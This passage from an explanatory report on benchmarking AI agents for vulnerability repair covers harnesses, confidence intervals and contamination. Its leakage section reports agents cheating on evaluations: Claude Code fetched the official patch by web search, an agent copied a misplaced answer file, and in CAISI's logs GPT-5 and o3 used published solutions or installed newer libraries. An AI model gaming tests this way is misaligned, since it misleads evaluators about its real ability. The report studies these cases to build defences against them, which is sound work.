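| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response theory combined with anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Task-by-task predictions corrected on a random draw | 3.3 | 4.0 |

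Most methods were more accurate than the plain random draw when the new models resembled the earlier ones, but most were less accurate when the new models were stronger. Running more items did not solve the problem. With 200 items, the fitted formula was still off by 11.1 points for stronger models, compared with 2.0 points for the plain random draw.

Only the last method in the table beat the random draw on average in both experiments. It predicts the new model's result on every item, measures how wrong the predictions are on the items the model ran, and corrects the estimate accordingly. Its advantage for stronger models was small, and doubling the size of the random draw would have reduced the error more.

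Vulnerability repair is particularly prone to this problem because scores have risen quickly. On PatchEval, the best score without test feedback was 23.0% in the original 2025 study. EviRepair reached 89.1% in 2026, although the tests may have changed. A subset chosen using the 2025 results would have to predict scores far above any in those results.

Rankings are more stable than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight agent benchmarks, none specifically about vulnerability repair. The best subsets explained 90% of the variation in full scores when the data included agents with the same harness, but only 65% when the harness was new. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell only from 0.95 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

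Ndzomga recommends running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks and preserved rankings better than the other selection rules overall. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench, it left about 20 tasks and gave an average ranking correlation of 0.92. Random draws of the same size averaged 0.90, but the worst draw scored only 0.70. Subsets of the hardest tasks preserved rankings poorly across the benchmarks because nearly every agent failed those tasks.

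The raw pass rate on such a middle group does not estimate the full pass rate, because the choice of tasks changes the score, as dropping CVEs did in Gatti Pinheiro's study. Ndzomga therefore advises reporting the ranking instead. The method also needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents, so Gatti Pinheiro's five models would barely be enough. A large jump in capability can also make the chosen tasks too easy.

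Some researchers choose tasks while the evaluation is running. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates separate contributions from the model and the harness, then updates the agent's estimated ability after each task. On SWE-bench Verified, this method helped most when the agent attempted only a few tasks, and its advantage had mostly disappeared after about 40 tasks.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that adding even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the harness could change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. A subset that represents the full benchmark well in one harness may therefore represent it poorly in another.

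## How much depends on what the model is told and given?

A pass rate also depends on the harness and the information the agent receives. In the study by Shi and colleagues, GLM-5.2's pass rate on SEC-bench's CVE tasks ranged from 49% to 93% across three systems with the same tools and a total of five hours per task. The prompt's instructions, the form of the PoC and the limits on turns, time or money can also change the same model's pass rate.

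### The same model in different harnesses

Some harnesses restrict what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly 60% of PatchBench tasks when run in Codex or OpenHands, but far fewer in the AIxCC systems Buttercup and RoboDuck. Shen and colleagues trace most of the failures in these two systems to the harness. Buttercup produced no patch for 23.5% of the tasks because its search component failed to find the relevant code. RoboDuck ends a run when a patch does not apply and it has no earlier patch on record. One component of Atlantis, the third AIxCC system, can change only one function per patch. Such fixed rules compensated for the weak planning of early 2025 models, but they limit newer ones.

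Running a model in an agent harness doesn't always help. In 2025, Wei and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the vulnerable functions in a single prompt, and it repaired 52 of PatchEval's 230 flaws. Given the same information in three agent harnesses, it repaired 53, 49 and 43. The best of the three cost $1.13 per task, compared with 2 cents for the single prompt.

Studies of ordinary coding tasks suggest that many gaps between harnesses are no larger than chance would produce. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as did rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks.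 Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, differences between models 2.7% and differences between harnesses 0.3%.

Token use varies more than the pass rate between harnesses running the same model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found pass-rate gaps of 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest was clearly different from zero. The number of tokens (pieces of text the model reads or writes) per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

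The exceptions depend on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on 445 tasks. Liu and Han attribute this mainly to OpenCode not resuming responses that hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks but by less than 2 on the other 445. Harness design also matters more when the model has limited context. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context. Shortening old tool results and intervening when the agent stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 of 169.

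GLM-5.2's results in the study by Shi and colleagues only partly fit this picture. OpenCode led Codex by 44 flaws out of 200 on SEC-bench's CVE tasks, too large a gap to be explained by chance, but Codex led by 15 on PatchEval. A harness that suits a model on one benchmark may therefore suit it badly on another.

### Build and test instructions

Le and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by running Claude Sonnet 4.0 in OpenCode twice on their 112 bugs. In one run, the prompt included the scripts that the grader uses to compile each project and run its regression tests. In the other, the agent had to work out how to do both from the repository. Everything else stayed the same.

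| Language | Bugs | Stops PoC, without instructions | Stops PoC, with instructions | Passes developer's tests, without | Passes developer's tests, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 25 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Go | 62 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Rust | 25 | 80.0% | 84.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| All | 112 | 74.1% | 77.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% |

The instructions made a large difference only in C and C++. Go and Rust projects usually build and test with standard commands, such as `go build` and `cargo test`, which an agent can guess. C and C++ projects use many different build systems and custom scripts, which are harder to guess, and an agent can't check whether its patch works without compiling it.

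These are single runs, and 20 percentage points on 25 bugs is only five bugs. If five outcomes changed by chance, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16. The result is more credible than those odds alone would make it, because the researchers expected, with good reason, the largest effect in C and C++. The number of bugs whose fixes passed the developer's test rose overall from 46 to 49, which could easily be chance.

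### A PoC that the agent can read

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues kept the build and test instructions and varied whether the agent received the PoC. For Go, the prompt included the text of the PoC, a short program that calls the vulnerable code. For C and C++, the prompt gave the location of a PoC file.

| Bugs | PoC supplied | Stops PoC | Passes regression tests | Passes developer's tests |
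|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (62) | No | 69.4% | 100.0% | 41.9% |
| Go (62) | Yes, as source code | 95.2% | 98.4% | 48.4% |
| C/C++ (25) | No | 92.0% | 88.0% | 36.0% |
| C/C++ (25) | Yes, as a file | 92.0% | 92.0% | 36.0% |

In Go, the agent stopped the PoC for 16 more bugs, an increase too large to plausibly be due to chance, but it passed the developer's tests for only four more. A readable PoC shows which function fails and how the program should behave. It is also the test the grader runs, so much of the gain may come from knowing the test in advance.

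Le and colleagues attribute the lack of change in C and C++ to the form of the PoC. A binary file shows that some input crashes the program, but not why, and the agent already had a crash report showing where. Their data do not settle this, because the agent stopped 23 of the 25 C and C++ PoCs without seeing them and so could have gained at most two. Their inventory also lists only 10 of the 25 as binary files, with another 10 as text files and 5 as source code. To isolate the effect of form, researchers would need to give the agent the same PoCs in readable and unreadable versions.

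### Three descriptions of the same flaw

The table shows each model's results on Gatti Pinheiro's 20 CVEs when the model is given the published advisory, only a report of the attack (diagnose), or little more than the vulnerability's location (locate).

| Model | Advisory | Diagnose | Locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
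| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Laguna XS.2 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Laguna M.1 | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 is first when the description is the advisory, but GPT-5.4 nano is first when it is the attack report. Gatti Pinheiro considers the differences between descriptions to be within noise for each model, so the change in leader is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at reading code or GPT-5.4 nano at tracing symptoms.

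All five models did worse when given only a location than when given the advisory. This pattern is more suggestive than a drop in any one model, but all five attempted the same 20 CVEs, so a few unhelpful hints could have lowered every result.

With the three descriptions combined, the only gaps reported as significant are the leads of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano over the two Laguna models.

### Limits on turns, time and money

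The 20-turn ceiling in the same study ended many runs before the agent had changed anything. GPT-5.5 and Laguna M.1 each made no edit in 16 to 20 of their 60 runs. On CVE-2026-33175, a flaw that let users log in with an unverified email address, GPT-5.5 opened the right file on its third turn, then read other files until its turns ran out. On a flaw in python-multipart, a library that reads web form data, it correctly decided to limit the number and size of headers. On turn 20, its last, it added three settings for those limits, but no code used them.

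GPT-5.4 mini and nano started editing sooner and almost never ended a run without an edit. The ceiling may therefore have hidden an advantage of GPT-5.5 over the cheaper models. But a long run can also mean that the model is stuck. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one. Only a rerun with a higher ceiling would show how many of the unfinished repairs GPT-5.5 could have completed.

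The lack of a command line affected the models unequally too. Laguna M.1 tried to call a command-line tool in 13 of its 60 runs and Laguna XS.2 in 9, while no OpenAI model did. The harness had no such tool, so every call failed, and the Laguna models sometimes spent several turns retrying. Part of the gap between the Laguna and OpenAI models may therefore reflect how well each family fits this harness.

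More money made little difference on PatchBench. Shen and colleagues raised the limit from $5 to $25 per task for three agents:

| Agent | Solved with $5 | Best result with up to $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 58.2% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.1% | 46.4% |

Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $15 let it solve five more of the 213 tasks, and another $10 brought no further gain. Codex had used up the original $5 on only about 14 tasks, so the extra money helped on a fair share of the tasks where the limit mattered. The experiment shows that $5 was nearly enough for these agents, but it doesn't show that a smaller budget would be.

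When runs have a time limit, a fault in the harness can look like a failure of the model. For example, Claude Code's hidden safety check added about 120 seconds to each command. Le and colleagues set a standard limit of 30 minutes, so the delays from 15 commands would use up all the time. They recommend discarding such runs instead of scoring them as failures.

### One harness for all models, or one for each?

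In PatchBench, the gap between two models depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Opus 4.8 by 10.3 points when both ran in OpenHands, but by only 2.4 points when each ran in its own developer's harness.

The case for a single harness is that every model gets the same tools, instructions and limits. If each model has a different harness, nobody can tell how much of a gap in scores comes from the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of ordinary coding tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). That difference is larger than many papers report between models. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that each benchmark standardise what agents may use, partly to make results comparable.

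Identical conditions can still favour one model, as the Laguna models' failed commands show. A low score in a fixed harness may mean that the model cannot repair the flaw, or only that it works badly with those tools. Tuning the harness for each model gives a better estimate of what the model can do. It is also closer to real use, since a company can choose the harness that suits its model.

Tuning introduces its own bias if evaluators put more work into one model than another, or adjust the harness until it passes the tasks they report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by a group of government AI evaluators, recommends always grading every model the same way, but letting the purpose of the test determine how far to standardise prompts and settings. It also recommends that evaluators record every change and tune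 on tasks that they leave out of the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the reported result.

That split is hard to apply to repair benchmarks because they are small. It would leave 46 to 69 of PatchEval's 230 tasks for the final score, and only 4 to 6 of Gatti Pinheiro's 20. Evaluators of a small benchmark would do better to tune on a different one.

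A fixed harness is better for finding out which model works best under given conditions, and a tuned one is better for finding out what a model can achieve. Publishing results from both, as Shen and colleagues did for two models, is more informative than publishing either alone. Liu and Han add that every comparison of harnesses should include a rerun, so that readers can see how much the score changes by chance.

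### What existing benchmarks control and report

To find out how common these problems are, Le and colleagues checked the 13 benchmarks and datasets in their survey against nine factors that can change a score. Five are used with agents: SEC-bench, PatchAgent, SWE-bench, its multilingual version Multi-SWE-bench, and Agentless, a fixed repair procedure tested on SWE-bench. Another five are used with older repair tools, and the remaining three are collections of vulnerability data with no way to run the programs.

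| Factor | Findings for the five used with agents |
|---|---|
| Strength of the checks | SEC-bench uses only the PoC, PatchAgent adds regression tests, and the others use test suites |
| Form of the bug description and PoC | The form varies, and none controls for the PoC's format |
| Project history | SEC-bench and Multi-SWE-bench leave it in full |
| Range of languages | Only Multi-SWE-bench covers several |
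| Agent's permissions | PatchAgent allows three tools, but none has a complete set of restrictions |
| Time limits and hidden calls | SWE-bench and PatchAgent document time limits, but none monitors hidden calls |
| Conflicts with tests the agent edits | SWE-bench, Multi-SWE-bench and PatchAgent do not prevent them |
| Build and test instructions | SEC-bench and Multi-SWE-bench do not document what the agent receives |
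| Internet access | None blocks it at the network level |

None of the five addresses all nine factors, though PatchAgent covers the most. The survey shows why two studies can publish different pass rates for the same model on the same tasks without an error in either. It does not measure how much each gap changes a benchmark's scores, and it does not include PatchEval or PatchBench.

Le and colleagues propose that every report of a repair score include:

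- the exact prompts, with any instructions specific to a task
- the tools available to the agent, including any network access
- where the source code came from and what the researchers removed from it
- the checks that a patch had to pass
- an analysis of the failures that separates bad patches from timeouts and harness errors.

They also recommend that benchmarks which supply PoCs or build scripts publish a second pass rate without them. The checklist has no separate entry for the limits on turns, time and money, or for the number of runs. Readers need both to tell whether a model failed to find a repair, ran out of time or was unlucky. Vats and Golev would add the tokens used and the time taken, because two harnesses with the same pass rate can differ greatly in both.

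## Could the model have looked up or remembered the fix?

An agent can pass a repair task without working out the fix. It can find the official patch while it works (leakage), or the model can reproduce a fix from its training data (memory). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes the same distinction and points out that an agent can look up a solution even if it appeared after the model's release. Testing on new tasks therefore doesn't prevent leakage, though it does protect against memory.

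In most benchmarks, the model could have done either, because maintainers have already fixed the flaws in public. The advisory usually links to the fix, search engines index it within hours, and later versions of the program contain it. Training data often includes the same code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six benchmarks of ordinary bugs and found over 85% of their source repositories in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models. More than half of the official patches were still present in the repositories' code. Training on such a repository exposes a model to the repaired program, even if the training data doesn't include the patch as a separate change.

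### Fixes found during the test

Le and colleagues describe three leaks in runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The first was through web search, which Claude Code allows by default. The task came from xz, a Go package for compressed files. After reading the bug description, the agent fetched four web pages, ending with the official patch. Eleven turns later it submitted a fix and cited that page. The fix passed both the PoC check and the developer's test.

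The second leak came from the project's history, which the researchers had deliberately left in place. The task was to fix a flaw in bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages, and the bug report mentioned an earlier issue. The agent looked up the commit for that issue and followed its changes almost line by line. Le and colleagues note that a human developer would have done the same. If the commit was older than the flaw, the maintainers could have used it too, so this is less clearly leakage than finding the later fix would be. But an uncleaned history usually also contains the later fix, often only a few commits away.

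The third leak was a misplaced answer file. In an early version of the harness, the grader kept the official patch in a folder that the agent could read, and the prompt referred the agent to that folder for build instructions. When the researchers recreated this mistake for a PHP bug, the agent found the patch's location in a configuration file and made edits identical to those in the patch. Permission errors of this kind affected about 5% of cases in one full run.

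CAISI searched the logs of its own agent tests for similar behaviour, using language models to flag suspicious runs and people to check them. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, it found three runs in which GPT-5 used a published solution to solve a challenge, and one such run by o3. On 498 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software and used it to write its patch. Agents had also found a Cybench answer accidentally left in a configuration file.

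Successful cases were relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but unsuccessful attempts were much more common. CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases. The models date from 2025 and neither benchmark tests vulnerability repair, so the counts do not show how often current agents look up security fixes.

### The effect on a small subset

Two looked-up fixes among 498 tasks can raise the pass rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. With 20 tasks, each leaked fix adds five points if the model would otherwise have failed the task, and nothing if it would have passed anyway.

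Suppose a model can repair 10 of 20 flaws unaided and finds the official fix for four. If it could have repaired two of those four itself, its score rises from 50% to 60%. In Gatti Pinheiro's study, GPT-5.5 also beat GPT-5.4 mini by two tasks when both models received the advisory. That study's harness had no command line, which made lookups harder, but in a more open harness leakage alone could produce a gap of this size.

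Even when few tasks have leaked, a small subset is likely to include one. If 5% of the tasks in a large pool have leaked, a random draw of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Leakage can also distort a comparison between models, because some look for the answer more often than others. CAISI's *Background* notes that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep to the intended task. It also cites a Scale AI test in which models' performance fell by about 15% when they lost access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks.

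### Closing the routes to the fix

An agent with a command line can download pages even when its web search tool is switched off, so the harness has to block the connection itself. An agent can also get the fix through a package manager, which downloads and installs software. In CAISI's tests, o3 sometimes used one to install the latest version of a library and read the corrected code.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes new rules under which coding tests run fully offline, while cybersecurity tests allow package installation and a list of approved sites because agents have legitimate uses for the internet, such as reading documentation. A repair benchmark is a cybersecurity test, but the rule for coding tests suits it better because the newest version of a package may contain the fix. The benchmark's builders can install the necessary packages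 before the agent starts.

Le and colleagues replace the history with a new one that contains only the vulnerable version. Every copy of the code needs this treatment. The benchmark PatchAgent removes the history from the copy it patches, but not from the copy the agent reads.

The answers need to be stored where the agent can't read them. Le and colleagues now give the agent a folder with only the files it is meant to see, and they run the agent without administrator rights. Only the grader can open the folder that holds the official patch and the developer's tests.

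CAISI also recommends reviewing transcripts, since a new model may find a route nobody had considered. Its AI reviewers became more reliable once they could compare transcripts with the intended solution. Evaluators can then discard runs in which the model broke the rules or count them as failures.

Vals AI reran CyberBench offline for version 1.1, but the new scores are not comparable with those from version 1, so they do not show how much leakage there was before.

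### DiffBLEU: measuring how closely a patch resembles the official fix

None of these precautions removes what a model learned in training. Remembering a fix also leaves no download or opened file in the transcript, so researchers look for signs of memorization in the patch itself.

Shen and colleagues give an example from OpenEXR, a library for image files. The maintainers had added a check on a limit, and Codex added the same check in the same place with the same return value. But Codex also wrote a new comment, worded the error message differently and changed the limit of a loop, so the two patches would look quite different in a plain text comparison.

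The researchers therefore developed DiffBLEU, which combines four scores between 0 and 1:

```
DiffBLEU = 0.3 × token match
         + 0.3 × weighted token match
         + 0.2 × syntax match
         + 0.2 × data-flow match
```

- The token match measures how many short sequences of code symbols in the agent's patch also occur in the official one.
- The weighted token match does the same but gives more weight to the programming language's keywords, such as `if`.
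- The syntax match is the share of the agent's code structures, such as a condition inside a loop, that also occur in the official version.
- The data-flow match is the share of connections between setting a value and using it that are the same in both versions.

The first two scores cover only the changed lines. They treat added and removed lines separately, ignore comments, and replace hard-coded numbers and strings with placeholders. The other two cover the surrounding code that affects the change.

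DiffBLEU flags a patch as memorised if its score is above 0.75. Suppose both token scores are 0.9, the syntax score is 0.6 and the data-flow score is 0.5. The total is 0.27 + 0.27 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.76, so the patch is flagged. Identical changed lines contribute only 0.6, so the surrounding code must also match to some extent.

Shen and colleagues had the model Kimi K2.6 write patches for two random samples of 100 ARVO flaws, the first to set the threshold and the second to test it. Three security researchers decided by majority vote whether each patch was substantially similar to the official one. In the second sample, DiffBLEU flagged only patches that the researchers considered similar, and 1.1% of the patches it did not flag were also similar. That percentage corresponds to one missed patch among about 90, so the evidence that false alarms are rare comes from only about ten flagged patches.

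The researchers then applied DiffBLEU to patches for SEC-bench's 300 tasks. In one setting, a model received the sanitizer report and the code that the official patch changes, but could not open the repository or run anything. In the other, an agent using the same model had the full repository, the PoC and the commands for building and testing.

| Model | Flagged, model with local code | Flagged, agent with repository | Agent harness |
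|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | OpenHands |
| Average | 11% | 25% | |

### Is a similar patch a remembered one?

The reviewers judged similarity, so the validation shows that DiffBLEU recognises similar patches, not that the models remembered them. Many security fixes are short, and some have an obvious form. If a program reads past the end of an array, two programmers working independently may add the same check on the same line. Wu and colleagues make this objection to similarity tests in general, and add that a model can remember the logic of a fix but write it differently. The flagged share could therefore be too high or too low.

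Shen and colleagues suggest that the rate rose from 11% to 25% because the additional context helps a model recall the fix. But an agent that can read the whole program and test its work should also write better patches, which are more likely to resemble the maintainers'. Only the agents had access to the repository, and Le and colleagues found that SEC-bench leaves the project history in place and permits outgoing connections. Unless Shen and colleagues removed the history and blocked those connections for this experiment, some agents may also have looked up the patch.

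The companies do not publish their training data, so Shen and colleagues cannot identify which patches a model memorised. They say they aim to raise awareness that models may train on old fixes and reproduce them without reasoning about the flaw.

Memory of the flagged patches could explain only part of the high scores on SEC-bench. Codex passed 97.3% of the tasks, and DiffBLEU flagged 22.0% of its patches. If every flagged patch passed and would have failed without memory, Codex would still have passed about 75%. This estimate does not account for remembered fixes that DiffBLEU missed.

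Le and colleagues offer another argument against recall as the main explanation. Copies of the official fixes would also pass the developers' tests, but many patches in their experiments stopped the PoC and failed those tests. The argument holds for the patches that failed, but some of those that passed both checks could be copies.

A model that saw a flaw in training won't necessarily remember it either. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), a study of finding flaws in the Linux kernel, reports that 84% of the samples counted as contaminated gave the model nothing useful to remember. In some of these samples, the vulnerable function itself was missing from the older dataset.

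Wu and colleagues estimate how much remembered fixes raise scores, without relying on similarity between patches. They first test whether a model can complete rare code from a repository, since success suggests that the repository was in its training data. They then check whether the official fix was still in the code at the training cutoff, the date when the training data ends. Removing the tasks that met both conditions lowered leading systems' pass rates on medium-difficulty SWE-bench tasks by more than 20% of their original value. The reduction shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which suggests that newer models depend less on remembered fixes. The remaining tasks are mostly ones whose fixes later disappeared from the code, so they may also be harder for other reasons.

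### Tasks newer than the training data

A model cannot remember a fix written after its training cutoff. *SIExBench* (2026), a repair benchmark for flaws that expose sensitive information, includes 56 tasks that are too recent for three of the models it tested to have seen in training. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rates in three setups were 28%, 34% and 35% on the 105 older tasks, and 36%, 36% and 38% on the new ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 26% of the older tasks and 27% of the new ones in one setup, and 40% and 36% in another. These results show no large benefit from memory, although the new tasks may have been easier.

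Differences in difficulty can hide the effect of memory. *JavaVulBench* (2026), which tests whether models can detect flaws in Java code, divides CVEs into those published before and after each model's training cutoff. The four strongest commercial models did better on the newer CVEs, which they were less likely to have seen.

Sorting tasks by the date the CVE was published can also make an old fix look new, because maintainers often fix a flaw before they announce it so that users can update immediately. If they add the fix in January, a model's training data ends in February and the CVE appears in April, the task looks new even though the training data may include the corrected code. Even Gatti Pinheiro's 16 CVEs that became public after March 2026 may have been fixed earlier. Sorting by the date the fix first appeared in public code avoids this problem.

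### Old flaws in changed code

New vulnerabilities are scarce, so Shen and colleagues changed old ones when they built PatchBench. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project as follows:

1. Reverse the official patch to obtain a change that reintroduces the flaw.
2. Search the project's later versions for the newest one that accepts this change.
3. Check that the program compiles, that the PoC causes the same error and that the official patch stops it.

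The official patch would still have worked at this point, so the researchers rewrote the code around the flaw without changing what it does. They renamed variables, rearranged loops and blocks, swapped the two sides of some expressions and added distracting code. A second tool made one more random change at each place the patch had edited, such as moving a condition into a separate function. The researchers fixed by hand any rewrite that broke the program. After these changes, a remembered patch no longer fits the code.

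On PatchBench, DiffBLEU flagged none of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.4% of those from Claude Code and 0.9% of those from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Close copies almost disappeared after the changes, but this does not prove that the flagged SEC-bench patches were remembered, because PatchBench also contains only flaws whose fixes are far from the crash. About 40% of the patches had a similarity score of zero because the agents had edited entirely different places. Running the same agents on the original versions of the 213 flaws would separate the effect of the changes from that of choosing harder flaws.

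A model may also remember the idea behind a fix and adapt it to the new code, which DiffBLEU would probably miss. Shen and colleagues warn that future models could train on PatchBench itself, and suggest applying the same method to newly discovered flaws.

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) used altered variants of flaws from Vul4J. A language model created the variants by making small edits to the repaired code that brought back the same test failure. In one case, the official fix checked a complete web address for attempts to reach forbidden folders, but the variant checked only the name of a parameter, so the protection no longer worked.

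Together, 14 older models repaired 8 of the 15 original flaws (53%) but only 10 of the 41 variants (24%), counting a flaw as repaired if at least one model fixed it. Every model did worse on the variants. One would expect this if the models remembered the original fixes, but the comparison is uneven because, according to the study's results table, 23 of the 41 variants came from three CVEs that no model could repair even in their original form. Without those three CVEs, the models repaired 8 of 12 originals (67%) and 10 of 18 variants (56%), so the gap falls from 29 percentage points to 11.

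One of the three CVEs also required a newer version of a library. The models saw only one function, so they could not have made that change even if the flaw was familiar. In another case, all 14 models reproduced the official two-line fix, which switched to a safer encryption mode and set the length of a security tag. They may have memorized the fix, but the safer mode is also a standard recommendation.

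### Repair models trained on overlapping data

Researchers can measure contamination more directly when they control the training data. *Rethinking the Capability of Fine-Tuned Language Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Han, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) studied small models given extra training on pairs of vulnerable functions and their fixes. Researchers usually score these models by the share of patches that exactly match the official fix.

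Earlier researchers had divided the pairs at random into training and test data. Maintainers often fix several similar functions in one commit, so one could end up in the training data and another in the test data. For two models, VulRepair and VulMaster, over 85% of the exact matches came from commits that also appeared in the training data. Han and colleagues retrained both models on older fixes and tested them on newer ones, keeping the amounts of data the same. VulRepair's score fell from 18.3% to 5.0%, and VulMaster's from 20.5% to 5.2%. Changes in the flaws over time could explain some of the fall, but overlap is more likely to be the main cause, given the number of shared commits.

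Han and colleagues also rewrote the original test functions without changing what they do. Giving the parameters random names lowered VulRepair's score to 12.0% and VulMaster's to 12.5%. Inserting a comment lowered both scores by about four percentage points. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on memorised code sequences.

They then built L-AVRBench, a separate benchmark of 70 flaws in C and C++ that grades patches with PoCs and functional tests. Given 36 attempts per flaw, VulRepair repaired 4 flaws, VulMaster repaired 15, and a third model, VulAdvisor, repaired 5. Only four of the 131 patches that passed exactly matched the official fix, so grading by exact match would have rejected the other 127. These specialised models are much weaker than current agents, and their results do not show how much GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8 gains from memory.

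## How much can six, twenty or sixty tasks show?

Even with perfect grading and randomly drawn tasks, a pass rate varies by chance. A model that can repair half the flaws in a large pool will pass between 6 and 14 of 20 random tasks (30% to 70%) about 96% of the time.

### The margin of error of one pass rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples of tasks. The true rate is the share of tasks the model would pass if it attempted every task in the pool from which the sample was drawn.

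For small numbers of tasks, a good choice is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate that fits reasonably well with the observed result. To check a candidate rate, one calculates its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a pass rate on n tasks:

```
standard error = √( rate × (1 − rate) / n )
```

The candidate stays in the interval if the observed pass rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. Solving for the two rates at the edge gives a formula, in which p is the observed pass rate and z is 1.96:

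```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
```

The best model tested on VulnRepairEval by Wang and colleagues repaired 5 of 23 vulnerabilities, so p is 0.217 and n is 23. The centre is 0.258 and the half-width is 0.161, which gives an interval of about 10% to 42% for the true rate. In Gatti Pinheiro's study, GPT-5.5 repaired 12 of 20 CVEs when it received the advisory, which gives an interval of about 39% to 78%.

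| Tasks | Interval if half pass (Wilson) | Interval if all pass (exact) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19% to 81% | 54% to 100% |
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 83% to 100% |
| 60 | 38% to 62% | 94% to 100% |
| 230 | 44% to 56% | 98% to 100% |

The width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many.

The exact interval in the last column is easy to check by hand. If a model's true pass rate were 83.2%, it would pass 20 tasks in a row with probability 0.832²⁰, or about 2.5%, which is the conventional cut-off at each end of a 95% interval. A model with a perfect score on 20 tasks could therefore still fail to repair about one flaw in six.

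### Why the usual formula fails on small benchmarks

Many papers use a simpler interval, based on the normal approximation:

```
p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )
```

This formula calculates the standard error from the observed pass rate instead of from each candidate rate. With thousands of tasks, the two methods give nearly the same result. With 20 tasks, the observed rate can be far from the true one, which makes the standard error wrong too.

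| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 23 | 5% to 39% | 10% to 42% |
| 1 of 23 | −4% to 13% | 1% to 21% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The second row matches real results, since several models on VulnRepairEval repaired at most one vulnerability. The formula gives an interval whose lower end is a negative pass rate and whose upper end is too low. For a perfect score, the interval has zero width because p(1 − p) is zero.

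Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They simulated results for models with known true rates on tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also contained the true rate too rarely on small tests.

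Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that initially treats every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For 20 passes out of 20, the Bayesian interval also starts at 84%. They consider the exact interval safe but usually wider than necessary.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions. Most repair benchmarks are too small for that, but the paper's methods for repeated attempts, related tasks and comparisons between models are still useful for them.

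### The full benchmark or flaws in general

All these intervals are calculated as if the tasks had been drawn independently, each with the same chance of selection. The 23 vulnerabilities in VulnRepairEval and Gatti Pinheiro's 20 CVEs were not drawn that way, so their intervals show only how much chance alone could move the score. No interval covers bias from task selection or grading errors.

If the tasks are a random draw from a benchmark and the aim is to estimate the score on that benchmark, the interval can be narrower. The draw has already settled part of the answer. For n tasks out of N, the finite-population correction is:

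```
corrected standard error = standard error × √( (N − n) / (N − 1) )
```

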